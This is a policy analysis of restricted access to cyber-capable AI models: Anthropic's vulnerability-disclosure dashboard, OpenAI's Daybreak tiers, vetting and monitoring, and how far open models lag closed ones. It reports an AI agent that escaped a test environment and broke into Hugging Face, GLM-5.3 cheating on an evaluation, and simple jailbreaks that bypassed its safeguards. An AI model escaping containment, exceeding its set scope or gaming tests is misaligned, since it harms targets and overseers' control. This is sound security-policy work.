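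Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 organisations and noted that Anthropic declined to name the additions. This secrecy makes later research harder because outsiders can't tell which firms belong in the comparison group. A hospital choosing between two software suppliers also can't find out whether either has used the model.

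Anthropic wrote in the same month that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Even if the number were only 100,000, the expanded programme would have reached 0.2% of them. The membership count understates the programme's reach, because one fix from Microsoft protects everyone who installs it. But if a company writes its own billing system, or depends on a small supplier's, no Glasswing member is looking for flaws in that code.

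## Records of programmes that restrict access to vetted defenders

Anthropic also uses Claude models to look for flaws in some widely used open-source projects whose maintainers are outside Glasswing. It privately sends the maintainers its findings but doesn't give them the model. Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard shows how many of these findings have reached each stage, from first suspicion to finished patch. OpenAI restricts access to its security models through a programme called Daybreak. It publishes less than Anthropic about results but much more about how people get access.

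### From 37,966 candidates to 629 fixes

By 2 November 2026, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidates, which are distinct crashes or suspected flaws counted before anyone checks them. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. A firm reproduces the problem, decides whether it is a real flaw and how severe it is, and writes a report for the maintainer. The firms confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%.

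Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 projects. Of these, 1,862 went through the firms, and Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, without the independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Maintainers had replied about 3,635 findings and fixed 629, about one in eight of those reported.

The 94.2% isn't a reliable estimate for all 37,966 candidates, because the firms didn't review a random sample. Anthropic gives priority to findings that look critical or high in severity. The confirmed total also includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach that part of the code.

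The firms had confirmed about 4,100 more findings than they had reported. Some of these were duplicates, but Anthropic says it has not reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity, and that human review is the slowest step. Until Anthropic reports a flaw, the maintainer doesn't know about it, and an attacker with a comparable model could find it at any time.

The table compares these figures with those from the dashboard's launch. The early counts of reports and projects come from Coopersmith's mailing-list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The count of 97 fixes is Anthropic's, as reported in early June.

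| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Projects that had received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Findings reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Findings fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these 164 days, Anthropic and the firms reported about 21 findings a day and maintainers fixed about 3. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the 4,458 open findings, even if no more arrived. They aren't getting faster. They had fixed 421 findings as of an update in late August, at about 3.4 a day, and fixed about 3.1 a day afterwards.

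The backlog of findings waiting to be disclosed is also growing. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (VulnCheck, 2026) estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates. The same reasoning gives just over four years as of November. Both estimates are rough because many candidates will turn out to be duplicates or false alarms.

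### Committing to a finding before revealing it

Anthropic can't publish the details of an unfixed flaw, but outsiders have good reason to doubt a company that claims thousands of discoveries and shows none of them. In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to take its word for the rest. The dashboard's ledger partly addresses this complaint by using hashes.

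A hash is a short, fixed-length string of characters calculated from a document. Changing one letter of the document produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the document. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company writes up each finding in a standard format that includes the project, the location of the flaw, a technical description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings so far. It then publishes only the hash of that document and a date.

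Once the maintainer has the report, Anthropic adds the finding's status, severity ratings and discovery date to the ledger. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic names the project and publishes the original document. Anyone can then calculate the document's hash and compare it with the one in the ledger. If they match, Anthropic hasn't rewritten the finding since it published the hash. If a security firm later changes its severity rating, the new rating appears next to the original.

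The method can't prove when Anthropic found a flaw. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day it calculated the hash or posted it on the website. An outsider can rely only on the day the hash became public. A matching hash also doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious.

Anthropic says it never removes a hash from the ledger, so outsiders can count the withdrawn entries among the 7,349. If it did remove hashes, it could make itself look good by listing many doubtful findings and quietly deleting the bad ones. But when Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see only a hash and a date, and can't tell what went wrong.

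A developer that withholds any defensive model could use the same method for its test results. It could publish a hash of the results on the day it decides to restrict the model, then publish the results themselves when it widens access. Outsiders could then check whether the reasons it gives later match the evidence it had at the time.

### VulnCheck's objections

In a June post, Garrity identified ten findings that Anthropic had not published by its 90-day deadline. Garrity also pointed to conflicting wording in the disclosure policy, where Anthropic promised details after 90 days or after a patch, whichever came first, but also said it would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Anthropic then left the ledger almost unchanged until late August.

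After that update, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported that the dashboard's figures were inconsistent. The headline gave 421 fixed findings, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. The main ledger listed 82 CVEs, while a separate CVE list had 70. The ledger also had more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones, which made Garrity doubt the figure, then 91.4%, for the share of findings the firms had confirmed.

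The withdrawals are weaker evidence than the mismatched counts. Anthropic's definition of a withdrawn entry covers mistakes, but also flaws that were already known and flaws whose descriptions Anthropic edited, since an edit creates a new hash and a new entry. Garrity has better evidence about false alarms from the maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool. Of the five findings the maintainer received, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Five findings from one project can't establish an overall rate, but they show how much worse the results can look to the person who has to deal with them.

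Maintainers had already patched 18 of the revealed findings before Anthropic reported them, about one for every eleven that the ledger marked as fixed. This is a rare direct sign that others are rediscovering the same flaws. In at least one case, another team, AISLE, had found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Rediscovery will happen more often the longer findings wait for review.

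Garrity also compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and maintainers 51.3%. Claude probably overrates severity, but Anthropic's choice of findings would also produce some of this gap. If Anthropic mostly reports findings that Claude rates highly, it will select many that Claude overrated, and any second rating will tend to be lower. On the other hand, maintainers usually record a rating when they publish an advisory, so the comparison leaves out most of the findings they dismissed.

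The gap matters for release decisions because developers often justify restrictions by the number of severe flaws a model finds. If a developer announced 1,000 high or critical flaws based on Claude's ratings, maintainers might agree with roughly 560 of those ratings.

Anthropic has since updated the dashboard, in October and again in November, without mentioning VulnCheck or the gap between 421 and 202 in its notes on the changes. In November it lowered its totals for findings reported and acknowledged, because many duplicated its other findings. It now counts a finding as fixed only if the patch came after the report, which should exclude cases like the 18. Readers can also filter the counts by who rated the severity. But the documents behind the hashes still contain no breakdown of how the ratings were reached, which Garrity had asked for twice.

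### Slow maintainers and steady firms

Open-source maintainers have fixed one in eight of the findings on Anthropic's list, yet Mosk found that the large Glasswing firms were fixing reported flaws as quickly as before. These results can both be true because Mosk timed how companies with paid security teams handled a fairly steady supply of outside reports, whereas Anthropic counts how much of a sudden surge has been dealt with by 680 projects, many of which depend on volunteers.

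Fix times can also stay the same while a backlog grows. Suppose a maintainer has time to fix four flaws a month, picks the four worst, and finishes each within two weeks. If reports rise from 4 a month to 20, the maintainer still finishes each of the four worst within two weeks, but the other 16 go unfixed. After six months, 96 flaws are open, but anyone who measures only completed fixes will see no slowdown.

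Maintainers are therefore in some ways faster than the 4,458 open findings suggest, because many of the reports are recent, some are false alarms, and some describe flaws that the maintainer reasonably considers harmless. But slow repair also delays reports of findings that nobody outside Anthropic has seen yet, because the company considers how many reports a project already has before sending more.

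OpenAI had a very different experience with two better-resourced projects, the Firefox browser and the Linux kernel, which is the core of the operating system. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI's researchers used the new model GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 severe, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. They also wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The projects have patched all of these flaws, according to CyberScoop's Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*.

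Firefox and Linux have many professional developers, so most projects couldn't match this. The help that comes with a report probably matters too. OpenAI's Linux work used an automated process that found flaws and wrote patches, and a maintainer can check a good patch faster than they can write one.

### Who gets into Daybreak

Daybreak grew out of Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI started in February 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's general model that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse a compiled program without its source code. OpenAI let the US and UK governments' AI institutes test GPT-5.4-Cyber. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*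 (2026) announced a limited preview of the next version.

In August, OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers, Blue and Red. The table summarises the current terms from OpenAI's help page.

| | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Any user | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
| General models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals on some models | Fewer refusals, including on the strongest models |
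| Models trained for security | None | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |
| Intended work | Code review and patching | Sorting flaw reports, analysing malware, responding to attacks | Writing exploits, simulating attacks |

An individual who wants Blue access has to be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and pass an identity check. Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, reports that the check originally required a photo of a government-issued ID, processed by the verification company Persona. The applicant also needs a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is present at sign-in. OpenAI turns off passwords and text-message codes for these accounts, so a thief can't get in by tricking someone into revealing them. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to meet these requirements or lose access.

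Organisations go through a longer process. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a business check by Persona, followed by OpenAI's review of whether the applicant is suitable. Red customers must make staff sign in through the organisation's login system. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts automated requests only from internet addresses the customer listed in advance.

After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects, and users must then turn it on for their requests. This is sensible, because a company of 10,000 people may need the capability for only twenty of them. Customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and can't pass access on to their own clients. Security firms that work for clients can join a partner programme. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, the partner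 keeps control of the model, and the safeguards may include logging and agreed limits on what to test.

In its April announcement, OpenAI promised to use clear, objective criteria instead of deciding arbitrarily who deserves access. Identity checks fit that promise. But according to the help page, OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That criterion requires judgement and probably favours well-known firms. The guides give no figures for applications, refusals or revoked accounts, so outsiders can't tell how strict the vetting is. The same is true of the academic models that developers share on request.

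### What the cyber models add

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of how often models complete advanced requests, such as getting past a login system or combining several flaws into one attack. The results help separate a model's skill from its tendency to comply.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
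| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, but this hardly changes the result because Sol itself still refuses nearly all of these requests. Blue is therefore useful for routine defence, while most of the added risk comes from Red access.

GPT-5.6-Cyber's advantage in skill was much less consistent. It did better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, and at finding new flaws and judging how serious they were. But it did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did better on a harder exploit-writing test when both models had 300 turns, though the gap narrowed with 600. Specialised training mostly made GPT-5.6-Cyber willing to do things that Sol could often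 do already.

In the next generation of models, specialised training may improve skill as well as reduce refusals. Johnson quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Cyber beats GPT-6 Astra, its strongest general model at the time, on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". However, OpenAI's comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from exploit data.

General models also need restrictions as they improve, and a policy that restricted only models trained on a harmful corpus would miss some of the most capable ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) classes Astra as the company's first model with a "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit new flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Blue customers can use Astra, but generally with the same safeguards as everyone else.

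### Monitoring and customers' data

Because Daybreak runs on OpenAI's machines, OpenAI can watch for misuse and cut off access. Johnson reports that for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added identity and account checks and made the model check in with OpenAI more often during high-risk requests. Customers who use GPT-6 Cyber under an agreement that OpenAI won't store their data generally have to accept a separate safety-processing system.

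Security teams have good reasons to dislike being monitored. Their requests may contain details of unpatched flaws, clients' records or the layout of a company's defences, and a log of those requests would be very useful to an attacker who stole it.

This tension became a public dispute in autumn 2026. OpenAI told Blue users with personal accounts that from the end of November it would use their session data "to improve our models", including safeguards against misuse, even if they had opted out of sharing. Security researchers objected that OpenAI could use their work to train models to compete with them. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, then told Johnson that users could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse.

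Matin's clarification answers the main objection, but customers have to trust OpenAI to keep safety uses separate from training, and the original message mentioned both in the same sentence. A researcher who doubts that separation may use an open model instead, and then nobody monitors the work.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on how AI developers can favour defenders, recommends that developers track how much people use a model, when they use it and how they sign in. This reveals many stolen accounts without exposing the content of requests. For the content itself, the paper suggests techniques such as analysing data while it stays encrypted. It also warns that developers may compete for customers by monitoring them less, which is a good argument for a shared minimum standard for monitoring.

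### Promote, manage or deny

*Asymmetry by Design* proposes a general approach called differential access, in which a developer controls who can use a model so that defenders gain more than attackers. It argues that developers usually consider how someone could misuse a capability but not which defenders need it. If developers refuse everyone, attackers may get the capability elsewhere while defenders are left unprepared.

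The paper describes three approaches. Developers should promote access to low-risk capabilities, if necessary by publishing the weights and helping defenders use them. They should manage access to riskier ones by giving different groups different permissions. For the most dangerous capabilities, such as a tool that would let a small criminal gang attack like a state, they should deny access by default and make exceptions for only a few defenders.

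To choose between these, a developer rates the model from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state) in each area of cybersecurity and uses the highest score, so a model that scores 2 at detecting threats and 5 at writing exploits counts as a 5. The developer then rates possible users by how securely they can handle the model and how many other people depend on them. In the paper's example, large software makers get nearly unrestricted access. Smaller security firms and researchers may use the model to write an exploit that demonstrates a flaw, but not to plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else gets the model with its standard safeguards.

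Glasswing resembles one of the paper's sample schemes, in which a small group of important software makers uses a model to fix flaws quickly. Daybreak is closer to another, which lets many verified researchers make requests that the model refuses from others. Anthropic's open-source work resembles a third, in which the owner keeps the model and uses it to test other people's systems. Anthropic sends maintainers the results without giving them access to the model.

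The proposal is weakest on when to widen access. The paper suggests that more defenders could join as people fix existing flaws, but judging by Anthropic's dashboard, those fixes could take years, and attackers will probably have comparable models long before then. A developer would do better to review access at fixed dates.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes checking each answer as well as each user. The system would detect when the model was starting to use advanced virology, for example, and stop it unless the user had the right credentials. This could suit a defensive model that is risky in only one subject, because people could use it for other subjects without being vetted. Wybitul also wants developers to publish the credential requirements so that people can meet them in advance. But requiring an institutional email address and confirmation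 from the institution, as Wybitul suggests, would exclude independent researchers. Wybitul acknowledges that access would be unequal.

The same tools could protect a hosted toxicity predictor. For a small text classifier like DarkBERT, hardware keys and business checks would probably be a bigger burden than the risk justifies.

### Where vetting fails

Vetting most obviously leaves out small maintainers. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that large companies can afford the contracts and compliance work that restricted access requires, while the open-source projects they depend on can't. Those projects then receive a stream of machine-written reports but have no access to the model that wrote them.

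OpenAI does try to reach volunteer maintainers. It says it has given more than 1,000 open-source projects free security scans, and its *Daybreak* page offers defenders $1 billion in credits. But individuals can't normally apply for Red, the tier for writing exploits, and a lone maintainer may need to write exploits to find out which of 50 reported flaws an attacker could really use. Access also wouldn't give volunteers more time. Most would probably gain more from a tested patch attached to each report.

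*Asymmetry by Design* points out that approved users become valuable targets themselves. The danger grows with the size of the programme. If each account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 5% with 50 accounts and 95% with 3,000. Hardware keys reduce the risk per account, but a developer that wants to include small defenders has to plan for some thefts and limit what a thief can do before the developer notices.

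A developer can close a stolen account but can't recall leaked weights, so hosting a dangerous model instead of sending out its weights matters more than exactly who gets access. A developer that sends weights to approved applicants gives up most of the protection that Daybreak's checks provide.

Vetting users also doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions while working for an honest one. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July was running on OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test environment, though OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber wasn't involved. In its announcement of *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI says it trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set, and Johnson reports that the training included a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in. If a model attacks the wrong computer, the verified customer will probably have to explain it, whereas a bank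 that hires a human tester can hold that person responsible for the same mistake.

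## Comparisons of openly available and restricted models

Identity checks and monitoring on a restricted model hold attackers back only until they can download an open model that does the same work. Government testers and private researchers now run both kinds of model through the same tests, which gives a rough idea of how long open models take to catch up.

### What the tests measure

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses ExploitBench, a test developed at Carnegie Mellon University. The test covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the percentage of 16 capabilities that its exploits achieve, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker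 chooses.

ExploitBench covers only one step of an attack, because the model doesn't have to find the flaw. The model has the patch, as an attacker who studies a security update would. CAISI's other main cyber test consists of 285 difficult hacking puzzles from a training platform at Arizona State University.

The table shows scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai is a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. CAISI tested the American models with their outer safety filters switched off to measure their full capabilities.

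| Model | Who could use it in July 2026 | ExploitBench | Hacking puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected defenders | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone, as a hosted service | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anyone, as a hosted service | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, as a download | 21.4% | 39.3% |

Mythos Preview was clearly the best at writing exploits, but on the puzzles it was no better than GPT-5.5, given the margin of error. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result on its own expert-level exercises, where GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to The Decoder. Mosk cites a broader academic test of 898 real flaws, in which Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120.

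Willison (2026) noted on 30 April, about three weeks after Glasswing began, that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. Anthropic's partners therefore had access to much of what Mythos Preview could do only a few weeks before OpenAI's ordinary customers had similar capabilities. But those customers got GPT-5.5 with its filters on, so an attacker couldn't simply use everything that CAISI measured.

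Average scores can also obscure whether a model can complete the most important step of an attack. In July, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due to be released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, more than half of Mythos Preview's score. But Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code, the step that lets an attacker take over the target. The most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

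### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI also tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete the attack without help.

Mosk reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In the joint test, GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and Kimi K3 averaged 17 and completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts. By then, the best American models had reached an average of 28.5 steps.

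These figures overstate how often the same models would succeed against a real company, because nobody is defending the network, setting off an alert has no consequences for the attacker, and the designers deliberately left a route to the end. If a defender had a 2% chance of noticing the attacker and shutting it out at each of the 32 steps, a model that always finished the undefended version would finish 52% of the time. With a 5% chance at each step, it would finish 19% of the time.

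Results from a harder simulation weaken this objection for the newest models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls and no planted route. Both OpenAI models broke through in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards off, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI has not yet reported how an open model performs on this simulation.

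Weak defences in a test matter less for comparing models, because the open and restricted models attack the same network. Weak defences could still distort the comparison if one model would set off more alarms than the other on a better-defended network.

Open models have also improved at long attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of multistage scenarios but solved none of them. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model's successor, GLM-5.3, completed some multistage attacks in Irregular's tests. GLM-5.3 also broke the rules in a separate evaluation, so a high score needs checking before it is treated as evidence of skill.

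### The lag in months

Researchers measure the lag by picking a score and counting the months between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of OpenAI's o1-preview, which the open model DeepSeek R1 matched 4.3 months later. The paper also describes two difficulties with this method. The first model to pass a given score has often had a lucky run, and testers usually run more closed models, so the lag may look longer than it is. Researchers also can't measure the lag behind today's best closed model until an open one catches up, so every estimate is for an earlier closed model.

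In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models lagged restricted ones in general ability by an average of three months. It later estimated a lag of four months for the period since January 2026. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4, a leading open model, was eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

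Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. CAISI uses some private tests that it wrote itself, so developers can't have trained on the answers. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on one of these, a software task, although Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 above the newer Opus 4.7 on public coding tests. Estimates based only on public tests may therefore overstate the abilities of open models.

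There are several recent estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, as well as the simulated networks. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months in 2025. The latest estimate, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), is based on GLM-5.3.

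Anthropic gives a shorter figure for the skill of building complete exploits. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) states that models comparable to Mythos Preview at this skill had arrived within five months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in stressing the dangers of Z.ai's open model.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
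|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues, September 2026 | Building complete exploits, GLM-5.3 | 5 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

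The last two rows seem to conflict. Counting back six or seven months from GLM-5.3's announcement in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. But both could be right if GLM-5.3 is better at exploits than at other cyber tasks. Z.ai's own model card, *GLM-5.3*, supports this by reporting the largest gains in the later stages of exploitation.

A reasonable working estimate is that open models lag restricted ones by four to seven months in cyber skills at the end of 2026. This is weak evidence about other kinds of defensive model. Toxicity predictors and virus models, for example, depend on specialised data, and nobody seems to have measured how quickly open versions of them catch up.

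### From a lag to a limit on delay

Once attackers can download an equally capable model, withholding the original no longer keeps the capability from them. The lag between restricted and openly available models therefore sets an upper limit on how long delaying a release can be useful. Setup time doesn't extend this limit, because attackers would need about as long to set up the withheld model as the downloaded one.

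Most defensive models are not the best in the world, and for them part of the lag has already passed. In rough terms,

longest useful delay = lag − how far the model already trails the best restricted model

with both measured in months, and zero as the minimum.

| The new model matches | If the lag is 4 months | If the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Today's best restricted model | 4 months | 7 months |
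| The best one from 3 months ago | 1 month | 4 months |
| The best one from 6 months ago | No useful delay | 1 month |

If a university group's model performs about as well as last spring's best hosted services, openly available models might match it by the time the group's paper is ready, so restricting it might no longer protect anything. The comparison should use the model's own attack scores, though, because a small model trained on rare exploits might be far ahead on one dangerous task and mediocre on the rest.

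The real limit may be shorter, because attackers may steal the weights or get around the safeguards on a hosted model. It also differs between attackers, as Commey's model of delay for separate groups would suggest. An attacker who can fine-tune only has to wait for an open model that can be made as good as the withheld one.

GLM-5.3 shows how much a model can improve with further training. According to its model card, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published two months earlier, in June, yet it more than doubled that model's scores on exploitation tests. In principle, anyone with GLM-5.2's weights could have done the same. Few people have Z.ai's staff, training tasks and computing power, but a state agency might. If fine-tuning gained such an agency two months, a five-month limit would fall to three.

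Less skilled attackers can't do this, so they have to wait until an open model is capable enough and will comply with their requests. That wait might once have been much longer, because someone first had to remove the model's refusals and share the result, but recent open models often have few refusals to remove. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to develop an exploit when the request wasn't openly malicious. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques.

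Cost isn't much of an obstacle either. AISI estimates that one long attempt on its simulated company network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the Claude models it matched.

### Security models that anyone can download

Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, published in April 2025, is a small language model for security teams. Cisco built it by further training the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 on about 5 billion tokens of public security text, such as threat reports and descriptions of known flaws. Cisco reports gains of about 3 points on multiple-choice questions about threats and 9 points on a test of identifying the type of weakness behind a CVE. That put it roughly level with a Llama model nearly nine times its size.

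Cisco released the weights so that security teams could adapt the model to their own work and run it on their own machines, where their confidential logs would stay. Nobody seems to have documented any misuse, although an attacker running the model privately would leave little trace.

The decision looks sound because security text is a mild kind of harmful training material, the measured gains were in classifying and explaining threats, and anyone could already download the larger Llama model. But these scores can't establish offensive value, because testing whether a model can name a type of weakness doesn't show whether it can exploit one.

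GLM-5.3 is a much harder case. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained it to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to the model card, the model's cyber skill grew faster than the company expected. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, and gave selected security partners early access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company then published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use.

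Z.ai therefore combined staged access with delayed release, but only for a fortnight. Vendors fixed only about a fifth of the vulnerabilities Project Zero reported in 2026 within 30 days, so they can't have fixed many in that time. The fortnight may have been long enough to find faults in the safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues' results suggest that Z.ai didn't fix them all.

### The case for openness

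The security researcher Joshua Saxe argued against restrictions in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (July 2026), published before GLM-5.3 appeared. He argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. In his view, skilled attackers gain less from AI because they can already break into almost any organisation by ordinary means.

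Saxe also thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, because dedicated teams monitor those models for misuse and block attackers. Open models are only a few months behind, and an attacker can remove their safeguards and train them further. Restricting closed models therefore mainly hurts defenders. He concludes that companies should offer their best cyber models widely as monitored services, and that American companies should also publish stronger open models. He fears that otherwise much of the democratic world will run its servers with models that China controls.

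The lag estimates and some recent experience among defenders support Saxe's claim that open models are close behind. Ondrejka (2026) writes in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* that the open model Hugging Face's staff turned to after the July break-in helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. He acknowledges that his company, which sells AI software to the military, would benefit from looser access rules.

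The argument about monitoring is weaker. Saxe cites threat reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft as evidence that AI has so far mostly improved existing methods of attack. These companies can write such reports partly because attackers use their services. Other attackers prefer to avoid monitoring, and De Gregorio mentions Xanthorox AI, a tool sold on criminal forums in early 2025 that was built to run on private machines.

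Even if attackers avoid monitored services, this supports only half of Saxe's conclusion, that more defenders should be able to use hosted models. It is a poor reason to publish stronger weights, because attackers could then use the same capability without monitoring. Saxe accepts this risk and thinks dependence on Chinese models is worse. But that is an argument for good American open models in general, and a company could publish one for everyday programming without its most advanced exploit skills.

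### Slow repair and permanent release

The number of defenders matters less than Saxe suggests, because most of them can't fix most flaws. A million companies may use a program that three volunteers maintain. Open-source maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws on Anthropic's list by November. More people with better search tools would have added to that list without speeding up the fixes.

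Even well-funded projects leave a gap between publishing a security fix and sending it to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the open model GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published for the Firefox browser but had not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws and built attacks on six recent releases. A user could have lost files and saved passwords just by opening a malicious page. The attack cost about $1,000 in computing power. Mozilla could narrow the gap by shipping fixes sooner after publishing them, but the experiment shows that an open model can already exploit it.

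So far there is little sign that attackers have used the opportunity. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) reports no increase in the use of zero-days by mid-September and suggests that old, unpatched flaws still work well enough for most criminals. That fits Saxe's view that there has been no crisis. However, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for only about two weeks, and attacks often come to light months later.

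The other reply is that if Saxe is wrong, a developer can restrict a hosted model the next day but can't recall published weights. This is a reason to try wide hosted access first, since the developer can still publish the weights later if little goes wrong.

In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo of the security company Aisle says the best argument for restriction is that states already have advanced hackers, so the danger is that more people could mount sophisticated attacks. She still thinks restrictions hurt defenders more, and compares them to the export controls on encryption in the 1990s. She advises security managers to assume that attackers already have capable models, which is sensible whether or not she is right about restrictions. Her company uses AI to find flaws, however, so it has its own reasons to want access.

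### Marginal risk and US policy

Much of this dispute is about marginal risk, the added risk from releasing a model compared with what people could already do with closed models, earlier open models or ordinary tools such as search engines. A developer can estimate part of this risk by comparing its model's attack score with that of the best freely available model. A full estimate would also account for how many people would use the extra capability and how well their targets could defend themselves.

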